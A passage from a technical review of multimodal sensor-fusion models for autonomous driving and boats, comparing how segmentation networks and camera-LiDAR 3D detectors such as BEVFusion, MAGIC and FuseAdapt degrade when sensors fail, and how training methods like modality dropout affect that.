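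On DELIVER, removing the event data made no difference to CMNeXt's score. The smaller version used on MUSES also kept its full score on DELIVER when only the events were missing, so model size does not explain the difference between the two datasets. DELIVER's perfect depth maps might, since a network can rely less on event data when it has them. In any case, a fused model that performs just as well without a sensor on simulated data may fail without the same sensor on real data.

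Other models cope much better on MUSES, though one of them has a different problem.

| Trained on all three (scores in mIoU) | Camera | Camera + events | Camera + LiDAR | Events + LiDAR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 43.2 | 43.5 | 49.1 | 23.0 | 49.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 45.6 | 40.6 | 46.1 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| FuseAdapt | 71.1 | 73.2 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 77.3 |

MAGIC++ scores 5 points lower with all three sensors than with the camera alone. The drop comes from adding event data to the camera, and adding LiDAR as well makes no difference. Zhang and Tan's comparison includes a later method by Zheng and some of the same colleagues, which drops further, from 60.3 with the camera alone to 47.9 with all three sensors. Training that makes a network less dependent on any one sensor seems to have reduced the benefit these two models get from combining them.

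Zhang and Tan's FuseAdapt comes closest to graceful degradation. Removing events lowers its score by less than 1 point, and removing LiDAR lowers it by 4 points. With the camera alone it scores 71.1, compared with 75.0 for a version trained only on the camera. On DELIVER, it scores 58.6 without depth, compared with about 60 for versions trained on only the camera and one of the two other remaining sensors.

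FuseAdapt's high scores owe a lot to DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. With the small network that MAGIC uses, it scores 57.5 on MUSES with all three sensors, still 8 points more than MAGIC. It falls only slightly short of its own versions trained on fewer sensors, which are a better comparison for judging robustness. FuseAdapt also leaves absent sensors out of its calculations, so it never has to process a blank image.

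### Expected scores and plain averages

With four sensors there are 15 combinations that leave at least one working, which is too many to compare by eye. Liao and colleagues therefore calculate an expected score, assuming that each sensor fails independently with the same probability *p*. A particular combination with *k* failed sensors then has a probability of *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁴⁻ᵏ. If *T*ₖ is the sum of a model's scores over all combinations with *k* sensors missing, the expected score is

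$$E(p)=\frac{1}{1-p^4}\sum_{k=0}^{3}p^k(1-p)^{4-k}\,T_k$$

The division by 1 − *p*⁴ corrects for leaving out the case in which all four sensors fail. For CMNeXt, the four sums are 66.33, 206.55, 216.53 and 79.11. At *p* = 0.1,

$$E=\frac{0.6561(66.33)+0.0729(206.55)+0.0081(216.53)+0.0009(79.11)}{0.9999}=60.41$$

which matches the published figure. This is 5.9 points below the full score, and about three quarters of that loss comes from the failure of depth.

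The ranking of the models depends on the choice of *p*.

| Model (expected mIoU) | Plain average | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 45.0 | 58.7 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| MAGIC++ | 44.9 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| StitchFusion | 42.0 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| CMNeXt | 37.9 | 54.5 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| GeminiFusion | 37.1 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 63.8 |

MAGIC has the best plain average, MAGIC++ leads at *p* = 0.2 and 0.1, and StitchFusion leads at 0.05. As *p* approaches zero, the models rank by their full scores, and MAGIC comes last. By the same formula, even CMNeXt overtakes MAGIC once each sensor fails less than about 0.8% of the time. Any claim that one of these models is the most robust should therefore specify a failure rate. Xu Zheng, the benchmark's project lead, is also the first author of the MAGIC and MAGIC++ papers.

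The plain average gives all 15 combinations the same weight, which is the same as setting *p*, each sensor's chance of failure, to 0.5. Three of the combinations have neither a camera nor depth, leaving only events, LiDAR or both. They make up a fifth of the average, but at *p* = 0.1 they would occur only 1% of the time. Most of the models score below 4 on them, and a model that labelled every pixel "road" could score as much as 4.

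On MUSES, MAGIC++ has a higher plain average than MAGIC, 35.5 to 33.3. Most of this advantage comes from the test with the event camera alone, where MAGIC++ scores 17.9 and MAGIC scores 2.7. With all three sensors working, MAGIC++ scores 8 points lower than MAGIC. Applying the expected-score formula to the three MUSES sensors at *p* = 0.1 reverses the ranking, with about 46 for MAGIC and 40 for MAGIC++.

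Published gains can also come mostly from averaging over sensor combinations. *Learning Modality-agnostic Representation for Semantic Segmentation from Any Modalities* (Zheng, Lyu and Wang, 2024) reports that Any2Seg beats CMNeXt by 19.8 points when sensors are missing. That is an average over all 15 combinations of the four sensors, and the lead is only 2 points when all four work. The 19.8-point lead also depends on using the lower of CMNeXt's two averages, 25.3. With the average of 37.9 from Liao and colleagues, the lead would be about 7 points.

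The expected score also has a weakness, because a small permanent loss and a rare collapse can lower it by the same amount. CMNeXt scores 22.9 when only depth has failed, which happens about 7% of the time at *p* = 0.1, yet its expected score of 60.4 still looks acceptable. For a car, the worst result after a single failure matters at least as much as the average.

Independent failure is a doubtful assumption too. The colour and event cameras on the MUSES car sit behind the same window. If each failed independently 10% of the time, both would be out 1% of the time, but that figure could approach 10% if dirt on the window caused most of the failures. With both cameras out, FuseAdapt would have only the LiDAR, with which it scores 46.6 instead of 77.3.

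## Removing a sensor from 3D object detectors

Segmentation models trained on DELIVER depend heavily on its perfect depth maps. Camera-LiDAR detectors often depend similarly on LiDAR because it supplies the distances they need to place their boxes. Many removal tests use BEVFusion, the detector by Liu and colleagues that combines camera and LiDAR features in a top-down grid.

### Where an empty LiDAR enters the grid

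BEVFusion places each sensor's features in the grid separately, so every grid cell holds two lists of numbers, one from the cameras and one from the LiDAR. The network joins the lists end to end (concatenation). Convolutional layers, which combine each cell with its neighbours, then turn the joined lists into a single set of features. The detector uses these features to predict where the centres of objects in each class are likely to be, and to estimate each object's size, heading and velocity.

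The convolutional layers need a list of fixed length. If the LiDAR sends no data, the program has to fill the LiDAR's half of the list, typically with zeros, as Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2024) explain in *UniBEV*. These zeros can disrupt the layers that follow, as in the segmentation models.

Losing LiDAR can also cause problems before this step if the detector uses LiDAR distances to place camera features in the grid. Grace-BEV, the fusion method by Zhang and colleagues, has one camera path that uses LiDAR distances and another that does not. Without LiDAR, it scored 0.0 mAP when forced to use the first path and 31.6 mAP when forced to use the second.

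A detector with an independent camera path can still fail without LiDAR. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) also named their detector BEVFusion, in *A Simple and Robust LiDAR-Camera Fusion Framework*, and designed its camera path to work without any LiDAR input. Zhang and colleagues, who call this detector BEVFusion-AD, found that it too scores 0.0 without LiDAR.

### The faults in nuScenes-R

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023) introduced nuScenes-R, the standard set of sensor faults for these detectors, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. They altered the nuScenes data in seven ways, one at a time. Several of them had also worked on BEVFusion-AD.

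- For a narrowed field of view, they kept only the LiDAR points in a forward sector of 180 or 120 degrees, or none at all. Some production cars have only a forward-facing LiDAR, so a narrow view does not always mean a fault.
- For missing object returns, they gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its LiDAR points. They had recorded a black car that returned almost no points on a rainy day, while a white car beside it looked normal.
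- For lost cameras, they removed one camera or all except the front one.
- For dirty lenses, they photographed mud spots on transparent film and pasted them onto the images.
- For misalignment, they changed the recorded position of each camera by 1 to 5 degrees and 0.5 to 1 centimetre.
- For frozen data, which counts as two faults, they replaced half of the LiDAR frames or half of the camera frames with earlier ones.

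Later papers added two faults. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) blanked all six cameras. They also cut the LiDAR from 32 beams to 4, a setting they took from Liu and colleagues.

The original 2023 results already showed a large difference between the sensors.

| Fault (scores in mAP) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | DETR3D (camera) | BEVFusion-AD (both) |
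|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 34.9 | 67.9 |
| LiDAR view of 120 degrees | 15.6 | – | 21.1 |
| Missing object returns | 28.4 | – | 39.2 |
| Frozen LiDAR | 26.1 | – | 34.4 |
| Lost cameras | – | 14.5 | 65.5 |
| Dirty lenses | – | 14.3 | 65.3 |
| Frozen cameras | – | 17.3 | 66.2 |
| Misaligned cameras | – | 24.2 | 67.4 |

The LiDAR faults reduced BEVFusion-AD's score by between 42% and 69%, while no camera fault reduced it by more than 4%. Three other fused detectors scored zero when Yu and colleagues removed all the LiDAR points.

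In the test with missing object returns, the cameras contribute little. CenterPoint keeps exactly half of its clean score, as expected if it misses every object without LiDAR points. BEVFusion-AD scores 39.2, only 5 points more than half of its clean score, although its cameras still show all the objects.

Yu and colleagues note that these faults are rare on real roads. They applied each fault to the whole dataset, so the scores measure how much a fault harms detection but don't reflect how often it happens.

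### Losing all the cameras or all the LiDAR

Zhang and colleagues retrained the detectors in a common setup and repeated the main tests in 2026. The last row of the table gives the scores of two single-sensor detectors, the LiDAR-only CenterPoint and a camera-only network that the team trained for Grace-BEV.

| Detector (scores in mAP) | All sensors | No cameras | No LiDAR | 4 LiDAR beams | 120-degree LiDAR |
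|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 20.2 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 57.1 | 33.5 | 45.3 | 38.9 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 48.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 62.1 | 41.0 | 54.3 | 49.9 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 41.1 |
| Single-sensor reference | – | 56.3 | 32.6 | – | – |

BEVFusion degrades gracefully without cameras, scoring 56.2, almost the same as the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. Without LiDAR it scores 0.0, although a camera-only detector reaches 32.6 on the same scenes. About half of the 66.9 points it loses are therefore unavoidable with these cameras, and it loses the rest because it cannot use the images it still receives.

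CenterPoint is a fairly easy comparison, because it is a different and older network. Liu and colleagues got 57.6 when they trained BEVFusion itself on LiDAR alone, and the fusion-trained version falls slightly short of that without cameras. BEVFusion-AD falls much further short, scoring 57.3 without cameras in the 2026 tests, compared with the 64.9 that Liang and colleagues report for its LiDAR path alone.

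Other teams have reproduced the collapse. Cha, Joo and colleagues (2024) list BEVFusion at 60.4 without cameras and 0.2 without LiDAR in *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble*. Park and colleagues measured 58.8 and 0.2, respectively. Across the three papers, the score without cameras varies by about 4 points, while the score without LiDAR is always close to zero.

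### Detectors designed for missing sensors

CMT, UniBEV, MoME and MEFormer all beat the camera-only reference of 32.6 when the LiDAR is missing. That reference is too low for CMT, MoME and MEFormer, which use a different image network that does better on its own. Cha and colleagues, who developed MEFormer, report scores for versions of CMT trained on a single sensor, which are a fairer comparison.

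| Detector (scores in mAP) | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|
| CMT trained on that sensor alone | 62.4 | 40.6 |
| CMT trained on both | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MEFormer trained on both | 63.6 | 42.5 |

CMT falls slightly short of both references, and MEFormer exceeds both. Park and colleagues report the same two scores as MEFormer's, 63.6 and 42.5, for their detector, MoME. Wang and colleagues trained single-sensor versions of UniBEV, which scored 57.8 with LiDAR and 36.9 with cameras. With one sensor removed, the fused model scores 58.2 with LiDAR, roughly matching the LiDAR version, and 35.0 with cameras, about 2 points below the camera version.

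Cha and colleagues switched off one of MEFormer's modules in the tests with a missing sensor, so a car's software would have to detect a sensor failure and switch off the same module to get the same result.

Even these detectors lose far more accuracy without LiDAR than without cameras. MEFormer's full score of 71.5 drops by 29 points without LiDAR and by 8 without cameras. The more recent *MambaFusion* keeps 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras. Better designs and training can prevent the collapse, but a gap remains because cameras measure distance much less accurately than LiDAR.

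### When a little LiDAR is worse than none

With the LiDAR limited to 120 degrees, BEVFusion scores 20.2, 12 points below the camera-only detector, even though all six of its cameras work. If it kept its full score in the covered third of the circle and relied on cameras elsewhere, it would score roughly 44, assuming objects were spread evenly around the car. The same estimate gives about 50 for MoME and MEFormer, which actually score 48.6 and 49.9.

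Park and colleagues varied the amount of missing data, and their results show that even the more robust detectors can do worse with a little LiDAR data than with none.

| Remaining LiDAR data (scores in mAP) | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| 4 beams | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| 1 beam | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| 60-degree view | 35.0 | 44.0 |
| None | 38.3 | 42.5 |

With a single LiDAR beam, both detectors score 12 points lower than with no LiDAR. CMT also does worse with a 60-degree LiDAR view than with none, while MoME does slightly better. Both detectors were trained on examples in which a whole sensor was missing, which may not have prepared them for one that returns very little data. Discarding the LiDAR data when only one beam is left would avoid the 12-point drop, provided the software can count the working beams.

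Losing cameras lowers performance much more gradually. CMT's score drops from 70.3 to 68.1 without one camera, then by 1 or 2 points for each further camera, to 61.7 with none. Yu and colleagues found that the front and back cameras usually matter most.

### Misalignment and frozen data

Misaligning the cameras lowered BEVFusion-AD's score by only half a point in the 2023 tests, while the camera-only DETR3D lost almost a third of its score. A 5-degree error shifts an object 30 metres away by about 2.6 metres, so a detector that relied on its cameras for position should have had a larger drop. BEVFusion-AD probably gets positions from the LiDAR and uses the cameras mainly to help identify objects.

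In MultiCorrupt, however, misalignment lowered BEVFusion's detection score by about 30%. The two tests may differ in the size of the error or in which sensor they move. If a test moves the LiDAR points, for example, the predicted boxes move with them and no longer match the labels. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the panoptic quality of leading camera-LiDAR segmentation models by 5 to 16 points.

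Zhang and colleagues tested larger errors than the 2023 study did, up to 5 degrees and half a metre, and delays of one to three frames between the sensors. Grace-BEV scored higher than the original BEVFusion under both faults.

In the 2023 tests, freezing half of the LiDAR frames cut BEVFusion-AD's score to 34.4, about half of its clean score. Yu and colleagues also found that scores fall linearly as the share of frozen frames rises. Both results suggest that the detector gets almost nothing right in a frozen frame.

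The age of the frames may explain this. The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, and a car travelling at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres in that time. If the test repeats labelled frames, even a parked car would appear that far from its true position, and the most lenient mAP threshold allows only 4 metres. A lag of a tenth of a second would cause much smaller errors. Frozen data also look normal to a detector that processes one frame at a time, but the car's software could catch the fault by checking when each frame was recorded.

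### Why scores from different papers disagree

Some detectors have been trained on the same fault they are tested on. Liang and colleagues report 41.5 mAP for BEVFusion-AD with a 120-degree LiDAR view, whereas Yu and colleagues report 21.1 for the same detector and fault. The higher score comes from a version that Liang and colleagues trained further on narrowed LiDAR views. That score shows that the design can learn to handle this fault, but not that it would handle an unfamiliar one. *SARFusion* (2026) similarly criticizes many robust fusion methods for focusing on predefined faults.

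As with the corruption test sets, the same name can refer to different faults. With missing object returns, BEVFusion scores 34.3 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and 63.2 in those by Park and colleagues. "Removing points with a 50% probability" could mean removing all the points from half of the objects or removing half of the points from every object, and the first is much harsher.

Park and colleagues probably used the milder version for at least some detectors. When they raised the removal rate to 90%, CMT still scored 62.7, compared with 38.3 without any LiDAR. If nine out of ten objects had lost all their points, its score should have been much closer to 38. In the 2026 tests, CMT beats BEVFusion by 30 points on this fault, and a mismatch of this kind could account for part of that lead.

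Retraining is another source of disagreement. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each trained a BEVFusion detector with modality dropout, which randomly removes a sensor during training. Without LiDAR, Wang and colleagues' detector scored 22.6 and Zhang and colleagues' scored 12.1. Wang and colleagues started from BEVFusion-AD and left out the usual data augmentation, while Zhang and colleagues started from the BEVFusion of Liu and colleagues, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about modality dropout itself.

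### What a test at night would miss

BEVFusion's worst weakness is its dependence on LiDAR, which a test at night would not have revealed. On the real night scenes in nuScenes, Park and colleagues list BEVFusion and CMT at 42.8 mAP each, and MoME at 43.0. In the same paper, BEVFusion scores 0.2 without LiDAR, while CMT scores 38.3 and MoME 42.5. Simulated darkness doesn't reveal the weakness either, since even the darkest level lowers BEVFusion's score by only 7%. Darkness and camera loss both leave the LiDAR working, and BEVFusion can still detect objects with LiDAR alone.

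Losing cameras can also make a detector fail. According to Yu and colleagues, MVX-Net, an older detector that attaches image features to the LiDAR points, falls from 61.0 to 17.5 when every camera except the front one fails. It scores zero without LiDAR, so it depends on both sensors.

The more useful sensor also depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues trained BEVFusion to map the road layout, the camera-only version beat the LiDAR-only one by 8 points of mIoU, although LiDAR alone is better than cameras alone for detecting objects. A car that uses one fused model for both tasks therefore needs tests of each task with each sensor removed in turn.

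## Training models to work with missing sensors

BEVFusion's dependence on LiDAR develops during training, so changing the training can reduce it.

### Why one sensor takes over

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss (a measure of prediction error) fastest. If one sensor makes the task easier than the others do, training mostly adjusts that sensor's weights. Once the predictions are right, little error remains to drive further learning, so the weights on the other sensors stay small.

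Suppose a detector should output 1 when a car is present and 0 when there is none. A car gives the camera signal *c* a value of 1 and the LiDAR signal *l* a value of 3, and without a car both are 0. The output is

$$y = w_C\,c + w_L\,l$$

and both weights start at zero. With a squared-error loss, each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the LiDAR weight grows three times as fast as the camera weight. Training ends when the output for a car reaches 1, at *w*<sub>C</sub> = 0.1 and *w*<sub>L</sub> = 0.3. The LiDAR then contributes 0.9 of the output and the camera 0.1. If the detector reports a car whenever the output exceeds 0.5, it finds every car without the camera and none without the LiDAR. A detector trained on the camera alone would reach *w*<sub>C</sub> = 1 and find them all.

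Weights that drew half of the output from each sensor would fit the training data just as well, and the detector would lose half of its output if either sensor failed, instead of nine tenths if one particular sensor failed. But ordinary training does not favour such weights. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed that a linear fusion model may not be robust to noise in one source even when two sources share information. They then trained a camera-LiDAR detector with noise in one source at a time and penalised its worst result, which made it more robust to such noise and preserved its score on clean data.

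Networks with several layers can neglect a sensor almost completely. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved that joint training can leave a simplified network, with a separate encoder for each modality, with useful features for only some of the modalities. This helps explain why a fused network can do worse than the best single-sensor one, and why modality dominance appears even in designs that treat all sensors equally.

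### Modality dropout

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which removes a sensor from some of the training examples. Grace-BEV, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same dropout rates as the detector CMT. Half of the examples keep both sensors, a quarter have only camera images, and a quarter have only LiDAR data.

In the toy detector, let *a* be the camera's contribution to the output for a car and *b* the LiDAR's. Training with these rates minimises

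$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a-b)^2+\tfrac{1}{4}(1-a)^2+\tfrac{1}{4}(1-b)^2$$

The minimum is at *a* = *b* = 0.6. Either sensor alone now gives an output of 0.6, enough to report the car. But with both sensors the output is 1.2 instead of 1, an error that ordinary training would have removed. The same fixed weights are used in all three situations, so the best compromise is slightly wrong in each.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance when they applied plain dropout to BEVFusion. Of the conditions they tested, dropout helped only when LiDAR was missing entirely, raising the score from 0.0 to 12.1 mAP. The score fell from 66.9 to 56.1 on clean data, from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras, and from 41.2 to 18.1 with only four LiDAR beams.

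CMT loses less accuracy when trained with the same dropout rates, scoring 69.7 on clean data and 37.8 without LiDAR. BEVFusion may lose more because it concatenates the two sensors' features, including the zeros that stand in for a missing sensor. The training schedule may also contribute.

### Training the cameras first

Grace-BEV adds a second camera path to BEVFusion that doesn't use LiDAR distances, along with modules that combine it with the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues train this enlarged model in three phases:

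1. They take the new camera path from a trained camera-only detector and train it for one more epoch (a full pass through the training data) without LiDAR.
2. They freeze the camera and LiDAR networks and train only the combining modules for three epochs, with modality dropout.
3. They unfreeze everything and train for another three epochs with dropout, in very small steps.

During the frozen phase, the combining modules learn from stable features, and the small final steps limit how much joint training can undo what the camera path learned. The following table lists the results of changing this schedule.

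| Training of Grace-BEV (scores in mAP) | All sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Nothing frozen in phase 2 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 |
| No phase 2 | 65.1 | 21.4 | 56.8 |
| Phase 1 from scratch | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |
| Everything trained at once | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| No phase 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |

Without LiDAR, the model trained with the full schedule scores 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only detector from phase 1, which scores 32.6. The schedule seems to work mainly by preserving what the camera path had already learned. Starting the camera path from scratch lowers the score by 15 points in the same test.

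The last two rows probably exaggerate the value of the schedule. Their clean scores of 41.6 and 23.4 are well below the 56.3 of the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. A model with two working sensors should do better than one with LiDAR alone, so these versions may have had too little training. Grace-BEV also has an extra camera path as well as a different schedule, so the improvement over plain dropout, from 12.1 to 32.8, reflects both changes.

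Zhang and colleagues also varied how often each sensor was missing, always keeping both sensors in half of the examples.

| LiDAR removed | Cameras removed | All sensors (mAP) | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

If training never removes the LiDAR, the model scores only 5.2 without it at test time, so training the camera path first is not enough to prepare the model for losing the LiDAR. If training never removes the cameras, the model scores 34.8 without them, far below the 56.2 of the original BEVFusion, which was trained without dropout. Removing only the dominant sensor, the LiDAR, during training has made the model more dependent on the cameras. The clean score hardly changes across the five settings,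 so dropout barely reduces this model's accuracy when both sensors work.

### Averaging the sensors that remain

UniBEV, by Wang and colleagues, avoids the compromise in the toy detector by changing how the network merges its sensors. The network uses the same kind of encoder for each sensor to fill the top-down grid. For each grid cell, both encoders start from the same learned list of numbers and use it to gather relevant features from their sensor's data. The camera and LiDAR features for a cell therefore have a similar form, so the network can average them instead of joining them end to end.

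The average uses learned weights, which the network rescales to add up to 1 over the sensors that are present, so missing data needs no placeholder. If each sensor in the toy detector outputs 1 on its own, the average is 1 with either sensor or both. Wang and colleagues trained UniBEV with modality dropout and found weighted averaging more robust than joining the features.

In Zhang and colleagues' common setup, the uniform encoders give UniBEV about 32 million more parameters than BEVFusion, and its score on clean data is almost 4 points lower. Grace-BEV adds only 1.2 million parameters, and when LiDAR is missing it scores about the same as UniBEV.

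### Ranking sensors in MAGIC and MAGIC++

Training for the segmentation models MAGIC and MAGIC++ does not remove sensors at random but chooses among them by comparing their features. With four sensors, it works as follows:

1. One shared encoder turns each sensor's data into features.
2. The model calculates a reference from all four. Zheng and colleagues use the plain mean in MAGIC++ and repeat the process at four levels of detail. The earlier MAGIC uses a learned combination at one level.
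3. It ranks the sensors by the cosine similarity between their features and the reference. This is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common.
4. It keeps the highest-ranked sensor, which Zheng and colleagues call the most robust, and the lowest-ranked, which they call the most fragile. It merges their features and learns to segment the scene from them.
5. A consistency loss encourages the two middle sensors to be equally similar to the merged features, since all the sensors recorded the same scene.

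Keeping the strongest sensor should help accuracy, while keeping the weakest trains the network on poor data. The ranking happens only during training, so the finished model does not use it to decide which sensor to rely on at night.

Similarity to the mean measures agreement, so the most useful sensor can rank last. In thick fog at night, the colour camera, event camera and LiDAR might all miss a pedestrian whom radar detects. Suppose each sensor's output is two numbers, one for evidence of an empty road and one for evidence of a person. The first three sensors give (1, 0) and the radar gives (0, 1), so the mean is (0.75, 0.25). The cosine similarity to the mean is 0.95 for each of the first three sensors and 0.32 for the radar. Replacing the mean with a learned reference could avoid this, but if one sensor dominates the reference, the ranking may just measure similarity to that sensor.

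The mistake does less harm than it might because the training keeps both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked sensors. The radar would still contribute to the merged features, however it was labeled.

An experiment in the MAGIC paper by Zheng and colleagues suggests that ranking the sensors improves only a little on dropping them at random. MAGIC averages 44.7 mIoU over all 15 sensor combinations in DELIVER, compared with 42.4 when the researchers removed sensors at random and kept only MAGIC's module for combining features. MAGIC's training does not reduce accuracy when all four sensors work. Learning from the selected sensors raised mIoU in that case from 64.2 to 66.8, and the consistency loss raised it to 67.7.

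At least with a small network, MAGIC++ is less accurate than MAGIC when all sensors work but more robust when some are missing. On DELIVER, it scores 61.7 with all four sensors, compared with 63.4 for MAGIC. Without depth, it scores 50.2, compared with 33.3 for MAGIC. Its average over all sensor combinations is 7 points higher, but this lead disappears in tests by Liao and colleagues, who used a larger version of the same network.

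Zheng and colleagues argue instead that a stronger network removes the clean-accuracy penalty. Their evidence includes a score of 61.8 for MAGIC++ with a Swin network on camera, depth and LiDAR data, against 53.6 for MAGIC. However, four of the seven Swin scores in that test, including the 61.8, match those of the small SegFormer network to two decimal places. The matching scores are probably copying errors, so the comparison is weak evidence.

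The later method by Zheng and some of the same colleagues scores higher on DELIVER with only the camera than with every sensor, as it did on MUSES. In Zhang and Tan's comparison, it scores 55.5 with the camera alone and 51.7 with all four sensors. With event data alone, however, it scores 32.4, compared with 1.9 for MAGIC.

### Learning from a language model in Any2Seg

Any2Seg helps its network relate one sensor's data to another's by training it to reproduce part of the output of a pretrained "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. The teacher, LanguageBind, converts text, photographs, depth maps and other data into lists of numbers that are similar when the inputs have similar meanings.

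For each training scene, a language model writes a description. LanguageBind converts the description and each sensor's data into numbers, and the program measures how similar each sensor's numbers are to the description's. Any2Seg then learns to reproduce this pattern in the similarities between each sensor's features and its own merged features.

A second loss trains Any2Seg to reproduce the relations between classes in LanguageBind's embeddings. The embedding for "car", for example, should be closer to the one for "truck" than to the one for "sky". Any2Seg averages its merged features over all the pixels of each class and learns to make these averages relate to each other in the same way. Neither the language model nor LanguageBind runs after training.

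Distillation probably accounts for only a small part of Any2Seg's results. In a small network with working camera and depth sensors, Zheng and colleagues' new method of merging features raised the score from 61.9 to 63.0, and adding distillation raised it to 63.7. Their breakdown of the distillation losses covers models with all sensors working. The merging method has a much larger effect when sensors are missing. At each location, it selects the features most similar to an average over the sensors. Together with a shortcut connection, this step raised the average score across all sensor combinations from 35.5 to 47.8.

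Any2Seg performs well without the camera, but without depth it scores 39.1, about 18 points less than SegFormer scores using only the camera. With only event data or only LiDAR, Any2Seg scores about 2 or less. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to teacher models that were trained on whole images and do not learn what each pixel shows. With all four sensors, including the simulator's perfect depth maps, Any2Seg scores 67.3 on DELIVER's night frames, 5 points more than CMNeXt.

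### Predicting a missing sensor in FuseAdapt

Zhang and Tan's FuseAdapt (October 2026) keeps the weights of the pretrained network DINOv2 fixed and learns a small set of corrections to them for each sensor. The corrections to a 768-by-768 table of weights are the product of a 768-by-8 table and an 8-by-768 table, so FuseAdapt learns about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000. The sensors exchange information only through some of these corrections. At the end, the network averages the features of whichever sensors are present, much as UniBEV does.

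Training begins with every sensor present. Later, half of the examples keep all their sensors, while in the other half each sensor has a 50% chance of being absent, though at least one always remains. The program then picks one of the missing sensors as a target. A second copy of the network receives the data from all the sensors and calculates the target's features, and a small predictor is trained to reproduce them from the remaining sensors. For example, the network has to keep clues to distance in its camera features so that a predictor can work out depth features from a photograph.

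The second copy keeps 99.9% of its old corrections at each step, so it changes slowly and gives the predictor a steady target. The copy and the predictor are needed only for training, so a car that loses its LiDAR would not run a program that reconstructs the missing data.

Zhang and Tan compared this method with plain dropout on MCubeS, a dataset for identifying materials from a colour image, a near-infrared image and two measurements of polarised light. Averaged over all 15 combinations of these inputs, dropout alone scores 43.7 mIoU and the full method scores 52.9. Most of the gain comes from combinations without the colour image, whose average rises from 31.1 to 48.5. The average for combinations with the colour image rises from 54.7 to 56.7. The full method also scores 1 point higher than dropout alone when all four inputs are present.

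Predicting features does better than a more common form of distillation, which averages 49.8. In that form, the network with missing sensors learns to match the final output of the network with all sensors.

The method assumes that the network is a good teacher when it has all its sensors, which is not always true. Zhang and Tan compared the network's segmentation using all sensors with its segmentation using each of 14 partial sensor combinations, for 102 images. Using every sensor gave a better result in 82% of cases and improved the score by 4.4 points on average. In the other 18%, the extra sensors brought no improvement, so the training may sometimes reward the network for predicting unhelpful features. This would matter more if a sensor was faulty in the training recordings.

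Zhang and Tan also repeated some of their MUSES experiments with three different random starting points, and one variant scored 54.3, 56.3 and 56.9. Gains of 1 or 2 points from single training runs, such as MAGIC's gain over random removal, could therefore be partly due to chance.

### Training by day for a river at night

Night driving is a harder test for these methods, because the camera still sends an image, but one that may be unlike any the model has seen. In *MULTIAQUA*, Muhovič and Perš (2025) studied this problem on boats in Slovenia. They trained segmentation models on daytime colour images, thermal images and LiDAR data, then tested them on 200 frames recorded at night on the Ljubljanica river. The four classes are water, sky, fixed obstacles such as the shore, and moving or floating obstacles such as boats and swimmers.

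Ordinary training left CMNeXt almost unable to use any sensor except the colour camera. Without the colour image at night, the model's IoU for moving obstacles was zero, even with both thermal and LiDAR data. Colour images are so informative by day that the network learned little from the other sensors during training.

Muhovič and Perš gave the network every training example twice, first complete and then with the colour image set to zero, and summed the two losses. In some versions, they also added two extra decoders, the parts of the network that turn features into labels. One labelled the scene from the colour features and the other from the thermal and LiDAR features. The finished model does not use these extra decoders.

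| Model and training | Day, mIoU | Night, mIoU | Moving obstacles at night, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt, colour camera only | 94.3 | 38.2 | 11.9 |
| CMNeXt, ordinary training | 88.8 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
| CMNeXt, second pass | 93.0 | 72.2 | 32.7 |
| CMNeXt, second pass and extra decoders | 93.6 | 74.3 | 37.3 |
| StitchFusion, ordinary training | 93.6 | 41.9 | 15.0 |
| StitchFusion, second pass | 89.8 | 74.2 | 36.9 |

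The second pass raises CMNeXt's night score by 22 points and StitchFusion's by 32, even though the training data included no night images. CMNeXt's daytime score also improves, but StitchFusion's drops by almost 4 points. An IoU of 37 for moving obstacles is still too low for a boat to rely on.

The night scores are probably too high. Annotators drew the night labels on the thermal images, which favors models that use those images. Muhovič and Perš also chose the best version of each model by its score on the test images, so the test was not fully independent of training. Neither problem is likely to explain a gain of more than 20 points, because the ordinary models had the same advantages.

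A dark image also differs from the blank one used in training. With the second pass, CMNeXt scores 73.1 at night without the colour image and 72.2 with it. MMSFormer, a third model, scores 67.9 without it and 64.1 with it. Switching off the colour camera in near-darkness would have helped both models slightly.

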